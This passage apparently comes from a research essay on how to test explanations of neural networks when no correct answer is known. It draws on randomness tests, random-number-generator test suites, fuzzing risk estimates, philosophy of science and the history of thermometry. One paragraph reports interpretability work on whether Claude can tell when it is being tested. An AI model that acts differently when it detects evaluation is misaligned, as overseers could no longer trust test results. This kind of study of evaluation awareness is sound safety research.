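To prove this, take any two functions that meet all three conditions and let g be the difference between them. Then g″ = −g, and both g and g′ are 0 at x = 0. The derivative of g² + (g′)² is 2gg′ + 2g′g″ = 2gg′ − 2gg′ = 0, so this sum stays at 0, its value at x = 0. So g is 0 everywhere, and the two functions are the same.

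Someone who had never seen the sine function could follow this proof and conclude that at most one function meets the conditions. A similar proof for explanations would establish identifiability without an answer key. But it would have to cover every candidate explanation, as this one covers every twice-differentiable function.

### How much a run of passes is worth

Without a proof, researchers can still treat passes as evidence. Suppose correct methods always pass. Let p be the probability that a method is correct before any tests, and q the share of wrong methods that pass every test so far. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a method with a perfect record is correct:

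p / (p + (1 − p)q).

In this example, p is 10% and half of all wrong methods pass any one test. The result depends on whether the same wrong methods keep passing. In the last column of the table, a fifth of wrong methods pass every test of the kinds in use. Each of the rest has an independent 37.5% chance of passing each test, so the overall pass rate for wrong methods on any one test is still one half.

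| Tests passed | Passes are independent | The same half always passes | A fifth always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 31% | 18% | 26% |
| 5 | 78% | 18% | 35% |
| 10 | 99% | 18% | 36% |

One test cannot show which column applies. After five tests, a method that has passed them all has a 78% chance of being correct if the passes are independent and an 18% chance if they are not. The last column is perhaps the most misleading in practice, because confidence rises at first but never exceeds 36%, however many tests of the same kinds researchers add. Only a new kind of test that rejects some of the fifth of wrong methods that still pass could raise it further. To raise confidence from 10% to 95%, a suite must let through no more than about one wrong method in 170.

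Researchers could estimate these rates by running deliberately wrong methods, such as noise generators, through the whole suite. This would show which tests share a weakness, but only for the wrong methods included.

### A universal test for randomness

Mathematicians have turned an open-ended collection of tests into a definition at least twice, both times for randomness. A fair coin is as likely to produce a thousand zeros as any other thousand-bit string. To explain why the zeros seem less random, we might list properties a random string should have, such as roughly equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

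An early attempt to define randomness shows how a list of necessary conditions can miss something. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed that an infinite sequence of bits is random if the share of 1s settles at one half in the whole sequence and in every subsequence that an allowed rule picks out. A rule might pick every third bit, or every bit that follows a 0. In 1939 Jean Ville showed that for any countable collection of rules, some sequence meets this condition even though the share of 1s among its first n bits never falls below one half. In tosses of a fair coin, the share would keep crossing from one side of one half to the other. Because Ville's result holds for any countable collection, adding more rules of von Mises's kind would not have solved the problem.

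*The Definition of Random Sequences* (Martin-Löf, 1966) begins by defining a test. At each level m = 1, 2, 3, ..., a test rejects a set of strings. These sets shrink as m increases, and at level m the test may reject at most one in 2ᵐ strings of any given length. The only other requirement is that a computer program can list the rejected strings. Martin-Löf argued that every test "of present or future use in statistics" would come with explicit instructions of this sort.

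He then showed that a program can list all the tests. It goes through every program that lists strings, and cuts each one off just before it would reject too many. Everything on the resulting list is a test, and every test appears on it. The universal test combines them. At level m, it rejects whatever test 1 rejects at level m + 1, whatever test 2 rejects at level m + 2, and so on. The share of strings it rejects is at most

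1/2ᵐ⁺¹ + 1/2ᵐ⁺² + 1/2ᵐ⁺³ + … = 1/2ᵐ,

so the combination is itself a valid test. If test number 7 rejects a string at level 20, the universal test rejects it at level 13.

By this definition, an infinite sequence is random if at some level the universal test never rejects it. Almost all sequences qualify, and the order in which we list the tests doesn't change which ones do. For finite strings, Martin-Löf proved that the universal test closely matches Andrey Kolmogorov's earlier idea that a string is random if no much shorter program can print it.

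The definition covers tests that nobody has invented yet, but nobody can fully apply it. The program for the universal test keeps adding strings to its rejection sets, and we never know whether it will later add a string that it hasn't added yet. Shen (2020) explains in *Randomness Tests* that we would eventually discover any property that makes a string non-random, but could never be sure that no such property remained. So even a complete definition can let us detect failures but not confirm a success.

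### Predicting the next bit

Instead of real coin tosses, computers usually use a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short random seed into a much longer string. That string cannot be random in Kolmogorov's sense, because the seed and the generator's program together are a short description of it. But this might not matter if nobody could find the pattern in a reasonable time. In 1982 Andrew Yao proved a theorem about efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length.

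In a next-bit test, a program reads the beginning of the generator's output and predicts the next bit. The generator passes if no efficient program does noticeably better than guessing at any position. Yao proved that such a generator also passes every other efficient test.

The proof turns any successful test into a predictor. Suppose a test accepts m-bit strings from the generator more often than strings of coin tosses, by a margin d. Start with a string of coin tosses and replace them one at a time, from the left, with bits from the generator. The acceptance rate rises by d over m steps, so it must rise by at least d/m in one of them. The strings before and after that step differ only in whether one bit came from the generator or a coin. To predict this bit, give the test the generator's earlier bits, a random guess, and coin tosses for the rest. If the test accepts the string, keep the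 guess, and otherwise reverse it. The prediction is then right with a probability of at least

1/2 + d/m.

With 1,000 bits and a margin of 0.1, that is a success rate of only 50.01%. But the formal condition excludes this kind of advantage, because as the seed gets longer, every efficient program's advantage has to shrink faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the seed's length.

One kind of test can therefore replace all the others, but it still involves infinitely many possible predictors, so cryptographers cannot run them all. Instead, they prove that any successful predictor would also solve a mathematical problem they believe is too hard to solve efficiently. The guarantee depends on that belief, and it doesn't extend to inefficient tests, which could try every seed.

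Martin-Löf and Yao fixed the class of tests in advance, instead of adding tests as failures appeared. They could also rely on an agreed account of how a fair coin behaves, and researchers studying explanations have no equivalent. A test of randomness is sound if it rejects only a small share of all strings, so we can check it without knowing which strings are random. We cannot check a test of explanations by counting how many it rejects, because it may reject the wrong ones.

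### The suites that people run in practice

People who choose a random number generator for a simulation or a game usually rely on finite suites of tests, which have grown as researchers found new flaws. The widely used software library *TestU01* (L'Ecuyer and Simard, 2007) has three main suites, SmallCrush, Crush and BigCrush. L'Ecuyer and Simard ran them on many popular generators and counted a test as clearly failed when its p-value was within 10⁻¹⁰ of 0 or 1. The generator in Java's standard library clearly failed one test in SmallCrush, nine in Crush and 21 in BigCrush. The generator Microsoft had used in Excel since 2003 clearly failed one, 12 and 22.

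The Mersenne Twister, introduced in 1998, did much better. It passed Diehard, the best-known suite of the time, and SmallCrush, but failed two tests in each of the larger suites. Vigna (2019) noted in *It is high time we let go of the Mersenne Twister* that the generator had become the default in Python and many other environments, although several of its defects were predictable from the start.

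Mathematicians could predict at least one of the failures because each bit of the generator's output is the sum, modulo 2, of certain earlier bits. A linear-complexity test finds the rule of this kind that reproduces a given sequence while looking back the fewest bits. For n coin tosses, that number is typically about n/2. For the Mersenne Twister it is never more than 19,937, so the difference becomes obvious in samples much longer than 40,000 bits.

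Vigna and a colleague had proposed several faster generators that use a similar rule but scramble the output by addition or multiplication. These passed BigCrush, and Google's Chrome browser adopted a version of one of them. BigCrush expects 32-bit numbers and the new generators produce 64-bit ones, so Vigna had fed in the two halves of each number alternately. In "Xorshift1024*, Xorshift1024+, Xorshift128+ and Xoroshiro128+ Fail Statistical Tests for Linearity", Lemire and O'Neill (2018) fed in only the lower halves, with their bits in reverse order. All the generators then failed BigCrush's own linear-complexity tests from each of 100 random starting points. The lowest bit of a sum is the sum, modulo 2, of the two lowest bits, so scrambling by addition leaves the old pattern in that bit.

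New tests have exposed flaws too. In December 2025, Schumacher, Nishimura and Matsumoto reported that the Mersenne Twister, which two of them invented and which had been in use for 27 years, fails a natural test based on the lengths of runs.

The suites were still useful. They exposed many bad generators, and as Lemire and O'Neill point out, the flaws they found would go unnoticed in many applications. L'Ecuyer and Simard state that every generator must fail some conceivable test. In their view, bad generators fail simple tests, while good ones fail only tests that are complicated or impractical to run. They want designers to start with a mathematical analysis of how long the output takes to repeat and how evenly successive values are spread, and then run the tests, rather than try algorithms until one passes.

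L'Ecuyer and Simard also admit that it is hard to measure how independent their tests are, because there is no single kind of non-randomness to compare them against. Researchers who test explanations have the same difficulty, yet the columns of the earlier table differ precisely in how independent the tests are.

The suites are least adequate for cryptography, where an adversary will look for whatever pattern the tests missed. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a suite of 15 tests called SP 800-22. *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues, 2010) warns that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator or replace an expert's attempt to break it. *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* (Saarinen, 2022) reports that people used the suite in place of expert analysis anyway, and that the example generators in the NIST document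 pass the tests although none is suitable for modern cryptography. It recommends modelling the physical source of the randomness instead. In April 2022 NIST decided to revise the document and reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators.

Some tests in the suite were wrong. Shen reports that the original version had 16 tests, and that NIST later deleted one and corrected another. The designers had set the deleted test's expected scores by running a pseudorandom generator they presumed was good. Shen suggests that truly random sequences could have failed the test. Tests of explanations have even less to calibrate against, because ordinary networks have no known correct explanation.

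### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

If a suite will never be complete, it would help to know how incomplete it is. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecology to answer a similar question about software. A fuzzer tests a program by running it on a huge number of automatically generated inputs. Böhme compared this to catching insects in a rainforest, with each input as an insect and each path through the program as a species. He then estimated the chance that the next input would follow a new path, using the Good-Turing formula:

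number of kinds seen exactly once / number of samples.

If a sample's kind appears nowhere else in the collection, that sample would have been a new discovery had it been added last. The formula gives the share of samples for which this is true.

Suppose we collected 40 reports of failures in explanation methods, sorted them by kind, and found that five kinds appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next report describes a new kind would be 5/40, or 12.5%.

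Böhme's example was a fuzzer testing a library that decodes images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had followed 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day, the chance was about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes, and the first crash would count as a new path, so the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

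Estimating the number of kinds still undiscovered is harder. A common formula estimates it by squaring the number of kinds seen exactly once, then dividing by double the number seen exactly twice. Adding this to the paths already found gave an estimated total of about 6,400 after 12 hours and about 5,200 after a day. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate was apparently much too high and the one-day estimate was too low.

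Both calculations cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate, so a bug it can never trigger adds nothing to the estimate. Similarly, the 12.5% is the chance that researchers who keep working as they do now will report a new kind of failure next. It could fall almost to zero while a fifth of wrong methods still passed every kind of test in use.

The Good-Turing formula also assumes that samples are independent and come from the same distribution. Many fuzzers break this assumption because, when an input reaches a new path, they generate more inputs like it. Böhme's estimates held up fairly well in his first experiments with such a fuzzer. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, argued that this kind of search makes a given error more likely to turn up over time, so the usual estimators substantially understate the risk.

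The estimate can also be too high when discoveries come in groups. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the 100th input enters a long, unexplored branch. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the formula gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one such element, of which there are only three, so the estimate becomes 3%.

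A low estimate would be weak reassurance, partly because researchers looking for failures in explanation methods also search in a biased way. A striking new failure attracts follow-up studies. If three of the five one-off kinds each got one follow-up, the estimate would drop from 12.5% to 2/43, or less than 5%, though nobody had looked anywhere new. A preference for publishing novel results would raise the estimate, because repeats that would have lowered it go unpublished. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of failure. A computer can tell whether two inputs followed the same path, but it is debatable whether misleading probes and misleading SAE scores on random networks are one kind of failure or two.

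### The definitions that current tests imply

Zhou and Shah reach a more general conclusion from their search for the explanation with the best faithfulness score. They argue that any score can serve as a definition, because it picks out the explanation that maximises it. Conversely, any method can serve as a score. If d(x) is the method's explanation of the input x, then we can score any other explanation e by

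−‖e − d(x)‖,

which is highest when e and d(x) are the same. They call this the definition-evaluation duality. They concede that using a method as a score looks circular, since it amounts to assuming that the method is right.

Treating a score as a definition is useful because we can then ask whether we would accept that definition. For example, with two labels, no method can beat occlusion on how often deleting the top-ranked word changes the prediction. Anyone who accepts this score as the definition of correctness should therefore use occlusion and has no reason to develop other methods. Zhou and Shah give a reason to reject the definition. If a review calls a film "great, superb and beautiful", deleting any one of these words may not change the prediction, because the other two remain.

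A suite of failure tests defines a correct explanation only if we add that any explanation that passes them all is correct. If the randomisation test were the only one, any explanation that changed with the network's weights would be correct, including the scattered dots. Adding measures of faithfulness and stability gives a better definition, roughly that a correct explanation is a map that depends on the weights, ranks highest the parts of the input whose deletion lowers the output most, and hardly changes when the input changes slightly. This definition describes reasonably well which inputs the output is sensitive to, but not how the network uses them.

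Even this definition is incomplete until someone decides how much each score counts. Suppose one map scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.5 for stability, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7. The first wins by 1.4 to 1.3 if the two scores count equally, but the second wins by 2.0 to 1.9 if stability counts double.

For other methods, the implied definitions are harder to accept. If an algorithm is correct whenever some reversible function gives it perfect IIA, then every algorithm for the task is correct under the conditions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem. And if the best SAE is the one that scores highest on spurious correlation removal, a dictionary containing exactly the true features can rank below one that doesn't, as it did in Chanin's experiment.

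Most researchers would reject these definitions and say they proposed only necessary conditions. That is fair, but to claim more, they would have to specify every test that matters and prove what passes them, as Martin-Löf and Yao did.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes fixing the questions before looking for an explanation, which is a step toward a definition. Suppose the questions are what the network would output after each possible change to its internal units, and an explanation is correct if it answers all of them correctly. This definition is precise, and it covers every future test that changes units and checks the output. But an exact copy of the network would meet it without helping anyone understand the network, so the definition also has to require some simplicity. Since a simpler explanation will usually get some answers wrong, researchers would have to decide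 how much error to accept in exchange, and they can't settle that by adding more failure tests.

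## What falsification requires, and whether these tests supply it

Physicists propose theories, test them and give up the ones that fail, and nobody expects them to define the correct theory first. Researchers who test explanations of neural networks could reasonably claim to do the same. But a failed test refutes something only if somebody has made a claim that the result contradicts, and in this field it is often unclear what the claim is.

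### Claims that rule something out

Popper (1957), in *Science*, traced his account of scientific method to Vienna in 1919, when he was helping the psychologist Alfred Adler with his work among children. He once described a case to Adler, who immediately explained it by feelings of inferiority without having seen the child. Popper came to think that Adler's theory could explain any behaviour. Under the theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, while a man who dies trying to save the child also feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue.

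In the same year, astronomers used photographs of a solar eclipse to check Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight. If the stars near the sun had not appeared to shift, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a scientific theory has to rule out some possible observations, and that it gains support only when a risky prediction succeeds. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) wrote of laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say". "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is always true, so we learn nothing about the weather from it.

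No number of black ravens proves that all ravens are black, but a white raven contradicts it. Popper wanted scientists to reject a theory only when they found a reproducible effect that contradicted it, because a single stray observation could be a mistake.

Popper called a theory "corroborated" if it had survived serious attempts to refute it. In his account, the severity of the tests matters more than their number. People have observed black crows far more often than they have measured the electron's charge, yet Popper considered Robert Millikan's value for the charge better corroborated than the claim that all crows are black. He thought that repeating a similar test soon adds little, unless it applies the theory to a new field.

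Popper distinguished corroboration from probability. Suppose one claim is that covering a bird's beak will lower a classifier's confidence, and another is that it will lower confidence by 20 to 30 percentage points. Whenever the second claim is true, so is the first, so no evidence can make the second more probable than the first. But the second rules out more results, so surviving a test corroborates it more. Popper would therefore have rejected using Bayes' rule to measure how much passing tests supports a method. He would still have agreed with the practical lesson that many passes on one kind of test are worth little more than a few.

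### What a method claims

An interpretability method is a procedure, not a hypothesis. The plain gradient of a network's output is a list of numbers that follows mathematically from the weights and the input. If the program has no bugs, the numbers cannot be wrong. They become part of a claim when someone interprets them, for example by saying that the pixels with the largest gradients mattered most to the label.

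Even this claim is hard to test until someone defines "mattered". It could mean that covering the ten highest-scoring patches lowers the network's confidence more than covering ten random patches. It could also mean that slightly brightening a high-scoring pixel changes the output more than brightening a low-scoring one. A map may be right in only one of these senses.

The claim also needs a scope. No number of failures can refute "Attribution maps can reveal what a network has learned", because the maps might still succeed somewhere else. One reproducible exception is enough to refute the claim that a method's maps always depend on what the network has learned, or that they never do. Guided BackProp is an exception to both, since its maps barely changed in the 2018 randomisation test but did change on tasks designed to require different parts of the image. Someone who wants to use the method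 needs a narrower claim about when its maps depend on the network.

Refuting a general claim about a method does not refute each explanation it has produced. A method that fails on random networks may still have marked the right pixels in a particular photograph, but we would need some other reason to believe that it had.

### The call for falsifiable hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that researchers relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and that many of their hypotheses were too vague to test. To show how to improve a hypothesis, they rewrote one about neurons that respond selectively to a feature, such as curves:

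1. **Very weak:** These neurons are the foundation of how networks function.
2. **Weak:** If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons.
3. **Average:** If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, disabling selective neurons should lower accuracy.
4. **Strong:** Disabling a curve-selective neuron should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and the drop should be larger for more selective neurons. If the network instead represents curves mainly across many neurons, removing that combined activity should do more damage than disabling single neurons.

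Nobody could say what evidence would count against the first version. The second is testable, but the neurons could exist without the network using them. The fourth specifies which images should be affected and gives a rival hypothesis with a different prediction.

Leavitt and Morcos also write that the fourth version distinguishes whether selectivity is necessary from whether it is sufficient. That seems wrong, because both experiments remove activity and so test only necessity. They acknowledge elsewhere that disabling single neurons cannot show sufficiency. It also cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons. To test that, they had trained networks with a penalty on neurons that responded differently to different classes of image. The networks mostly did as well without such neurons, and sometimes better.

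Leavitt and Morcos apply the same standard to the claim that attribution maps help people understand a network. If the maps help, people who see them should predict the network's answers better. In one study that Leavitt and Morcos cite, the maps did not improve people's predictions, and in another the maps helped only slightly.

Six years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues included falsifiable claims in *Position*'s checklist for explainability papers. They ask whether any experiment could refute a paper's main claim, and recommend the 2018 randomisation tests as an example. In their literature survey, 56% of papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness. But Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that the available tests measure different things and can disagree about the same method. A paper could therefore satisfy this checklist item with a test that its method was almost certain to pass.

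Falsifiability is a low standard. Suppose a team trains an autoencoder to reconstruct activations, then tests how well it does so on new text. The autoencoder could fail, so the test meets the standard, but it mainly shows whether the training worked. Teams that design their own tests can also choose ones that suit their methods. A more demanding test would use the explanation to do something. If a network uses a particular neuron to recognise dogs, disabling that neuron should stop the network from recognising dogs and leave its other abilities mostly intact.

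### A test that false descriptions can pass

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld make a similar objection to a recent method from Anthropic, in which one language model describes an activation in a few English phrases and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the models for recovering the original, and the reconstructions capture about 60 to 80% of the variance.

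This test can fail, but Šekrst and Geld argue that it does not check whether the description is true. They imagine a description with two parts, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part might be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

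Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, in which the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers thought the model first activated a feature for Texas and then used it to answer "Austin". If so, replacing the Texas feature with one for California should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. This was a risky prediction about the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld want researchers to run this kind of check on at least a sample of the descriptions, and to label untested claims about what an activation does as hypotheses. The check must be able to refute the description, and the model that writes the descriptions must not have been able to adapt to the check in training.

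Šekrst and Geld do not measure how often false descriptions pass the reconstruction test. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's own experiments, in which removing a true claim about the input text from a description increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one. The score is therefore somewhat sensitive to truth. But removing a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than removing an unrelated false one, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the subject. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. None of this evidence covers claims about what the model is doing, which worry them most.

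One proposed test is to edit the doubtful part of a description and reconstruct the activation again. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score never supported that part. If it changes, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the description implies. Anthropic's researchers have already done this with a description of Claude planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". When they changed the word to "mouse", the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

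### What to blame when a prediction fails

In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists can never test a hypothesis by itself. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis H, they also need auxiliary assumptions A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, such as that their instruments work and that nothing else is interfering. If the prediction fails, they can conclude only that at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

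In the 19th century, for example, astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had placed it. Mercury's orbit did not fit either, so some astronomers looked for another planet, but there was none. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained the orbit in 1915. In both cases, the failed predictions alone did not show whether the error was in the theory or in the assumption about the planets.

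When an attribution method fails a randomisation test, the fault may lie with the method, the similarity measure or the task. This is Duhem's problem, and it also arose in research on selective neurons. According to Leavitt and Morcos, experiments that disabled one neuron at a time suggested that selective neurons were no more important than others. This conclusion assumed that no other neuron could compensate for the disabled one. When another team disabled many neurons together, selectivity appeared to be mildly beneficial.

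Even the Texas experiment relied on an auxiliary assumption. The researchers had found the Texas feature in a substitute model trained to imitate Claude. If Claude had not answered "Sacramento", they could have blamed the substitute and kept their explanation.

Popper accepted that logic never forces anyone to abandon a theory, so he proposed a rule that scientists should add an auxiliary assumption only if it makes the theory more testable. His example of a bad assumption was the hypothesis that objects shrink in the direction they move, which explained why physicists had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. He wrote that this hypothesis had no testable consequences, but admitted in a later footnote that he was mistaken and that it was only less testable than Einstein's alternative. An auxiliary assumption can therefore be more or less ad hoc.

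### Repairs that predict something new

The philosopher Imre Lakatos developed the idea of falsification around 1970 by judging a series of theories instead of a single one. He called a change to a theory progressive if the new version made new predictions and some of them came true. If scientists only adjusted the theory to fit each new failure, he called the series degenerating. Adding an unseen planet to save Newton's theory was progressive because it predicted where astronomers would find Neptune.

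Integrated gradients was designed to repair a failure of the plain gradient. Leavitt and Morcos describe the test, which is called sensitivity. If the input differs from a baseline in one feature and the network's output differs too, that feature should have a nonzero score. Suppose the output is

f(x) = min(x, 1),

the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. Moving from the baseline to the input raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the plain gradient fails. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is exactly the change in output.

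With several inputs, the scores always add up to the total change in output. This property is useful, but it follows from calculus, so no experiment on a network could refute it. To get a new prediction, we have to say what an individual score means.

One possibility is that returning an input to its baseline lowers the output by that input's score. This works if the inputs act separately, but consider

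f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1),

with both inputs equal to 1 and both baselines equal to 0. By symmetry, each input has a score of 0.5. But if we set either input to 0, the output is still 1. On this interpretation, the repair predicts something new, and the prediction is false.

We could instead interpret the score as a fair share of the credit for the output. A share of 0.5 each seems reasonable here, but no experiment on this network could count against it. In Lakatos's terms, the repair accommodates the old failure without predicting anything new about the network. Integrated gradients may still be better for someone who wants scores that account for the whole output.

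Leavitt and Morcos mention that researchers have repeatedly designed new attribution methods to fix the faults of old ones, and that others have then found serious limitations in the new methods. They see this as a normal part of science. Lakatos would have agreed only if the newer methods came with more successful predictions than the older ones. Gupta and Arora's competition between labels, for instance, suggests that covering the deleted pixels should hardly affect which label wins, but they did not test this prediction.

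### Whether a false claim would have failed

Popper wanted severe tests but had no general way to calculate how severe a test was. Since the 1990s, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has developed a more exact requirement. A claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and if the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. In the simplest case,

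severity = 1 − probability of passing if the claim is false.

A model can get a perfect score on a test that has almost no severity. With a flexible enough matching function, Sutter and colleagues perfectly aligned an algorithm with a trained language model, but also with randomly initialised models that could not do the task. The probability of a false pass was therefore close to 1, at least for random models. The trained model may still use the algorithm, but its score is hardly any evidence that it does.

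The same alignments did badly on sentences with new names, so that test was more severe. We still can't give it a single severity, because the claim could be false in other ways. For example, a trained model might use a different algorithm, and the rate of false passes for such models could be quite different from that for random models.

The same experiment can be a severe test of one claim and a weak test of another. Anthropic's researchers used their English descriptions to study whether Claude could tell when it was being tested. As expected, the descriptions mentioned testing less often when the researchers made prompts more realistic, and more often when they made them less realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. But a state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would have produced the same result,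 so the experiment was not a severe test of the claim that Claude believed it was being tested.

Severity also depends on how researchers arrived at the result. A team that tries 20 incorrect variants of a method and reports only one that passes might calculate a severity of 90%, because each variant had a 10% chance of passing. But the chance that at least one would pass was 88%, so the severity of the whole procedure was 12%.

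Mayo's requirement is easiest to apply in statistics, where researchers can often calculate what would happen if a claim were false. This is harder to do for an explanation of a network, because "this explanation is wrong" covers every other explanation of the network, including ones nobody has proposed.

### Explanations nobody has thought of

If a crime has three suspects and two have alibis, that proves the third guilty only if nobody else could have done it. In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists often face this problem without knowing it. They choose the best of the theories they have thought of, and someone later thinks of another that the old evidence supported equally well.

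One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that the parts of a parent's body give off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the same parts in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin did not consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. Eliminating the rivals Darwin knew about would not have led him to that idea.

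Researchers had a similar problem with the networks trained on group operations. In 2023 nobody had proposed the broader explanation that appeared in 2025, so the 2023 explanation could have beaten every known rival and still been incomplete.

A main reply to Stanford is that scientists do not have to think of every alternative individually. The philosopher John Earman had already discussed an example from physics. Physicists can describe a large class of theories of gravity by ten numbers, one of which determines how much the sun bends light. Measuring the bending rules out every theory in the class that gives a different value, including theories nobody has written down. The argument is strong when scientists can describe the whole class, though the correct theory could still lie outside it.

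Experiments on networks can work in the same way. When replacing the Texas feature changed Claude's answer to "Sacramento", the result counted against every explanation in which that feature had no influence on the answer, including any that nobody had proposed. Every explanation that predicts "Sacramento" remains, and researchers then need an experiment for which those explanations predict different results.

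Other philosophers have replied that old theories are often partly right, and that we can believe the parts that survive. The 2025 account of the group networks did include both earlier explanations. Stanford answers that scientists usually identify the surviving parts only after the new theory is available. Someone using the first explanation in 2023 could not have known which parts of it to rely on.

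### Testing instruments and testing theories

Researchers who test each other's methods for failures are doing much of what Popper recommended. They look for cases where a method should fail if it does not work, and the more careful ones do not treat a pass as proof. The main difference is that most failure tests examine instruments, while Popper was writing about theories. This is unsurprising because, according to *Position*, most papers in the field propose a new method.

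A failure means something different for a theory than for an instrument. If a theory's prediction fails and the auxiliary assumptions are sound, the theory is false, whereas a bad reading from an instrument helps its users learn where it works. A kitchen scale that is inaccurate above five kilograms can still weigh a kilogram of flour. Similarly, Guided BackProp's failure on ordinary digits is a good reason not to use it on them, but a weaker reason to reject it for every task.

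Explanations of particular networks are closer to theories. The Texas explanation implied a definite answer to a new question, and later research showed that explanations of the group networks were incomplete. Researchers can test such claims without first settling whether the method that suggested them is generally reliable, because the origin of a hypothesis matters little if the test is severe.

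But people usually want a method so that they do not have to run a new experiment for every explanation it produces. For that, they need a general claim about the method, such as that its scores for a certain kind of network are within a certain distance of the effect of removing each part of the input. This claim rules out many possible results, and researchers can test it by removing the parts. To test a claim that the scores match the network's real reasoning, they need an independent way to measure that reasoning. The scientists who built the first thermometers and psychological tests faced a similar problem.

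## How other sciences test without an answer key

Early 19th-century scientists had to judge which thermometer was right without knowing the true temperature. Psychologists measuring anxiety, programmers checking calculations whose answers nobody knows, and neuroscientists studying the brain have the same difficulty. Researchers in all four fields devised tests that do not need the right answer. These tests exposed many bad instruments and results, but only thermometry later gained a generally accepted definition of what was being measured.

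### Thermometers that agree with each other

A simple thermometer has a scale marked 0 at the liquid's level in freezing water and 100 at its level in boiling water, with equal degrees in between. Thermometers with different liquids agree at 0 and 100 but not in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26. Showing that mercury expands evenly as temperature rises would require measuring the temperature with a thermometer already known to be right. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang tells the history of this problem in a 2004 book, which NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature* summarise.

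In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should end up exactly halfway between the two temperatures. In a mixture that should have been at 40 on De Luc's 80-degree scale, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. Mercury came closest, but the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler.

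In 1847, Henri Victor Regnault published a test of thermometers that needed no theory of heat. It required only that thermometers of the same type give the same reading in the same situation. He made mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass and compared them with an air thermometer, which measures temperature by the pressure of the air inside it.

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
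|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

At the highest temperature, the two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees. Air thermometers filled to different densities never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, even near 340 degrees. Regnault therefore stopped using mercury for temperatures above 100 degrees.

Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, points out that Regnault had shown the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals, not that it was correct. Regnault's failure test relied on the principle that a real quantity has only one value in a given situation, and a wrong thermometer could satisfy that too. If someone relabelled every air thermometer to show t²/100 wherever it now shows t, they would all still read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. Between those points they would still agree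 closely with each other, but they would read 25 where the originals read 50.

Regnault was also fortunate that his test gave a clear winner. Chang notes that several types of thermometer might have passed while disagreeing with each other, or none might have passed.

### Kelvin's two definitions

In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, accepted that Regnault's methods were good enough for any practical purpose. But he still considered the scale arbitrary because it depended on how one particular substance behaves. Most gases gave nearly the same readings as air, but some, such as sulphur dioxide, did not.

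Thomson based a new temperature scale on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. Heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one can do work, and Carnot had argued that the work an ideal engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine uses steam or air. Thomson therefore defined a degree so that a unit of heat falling by one degree would do the same amount of work anywhere on the scale.

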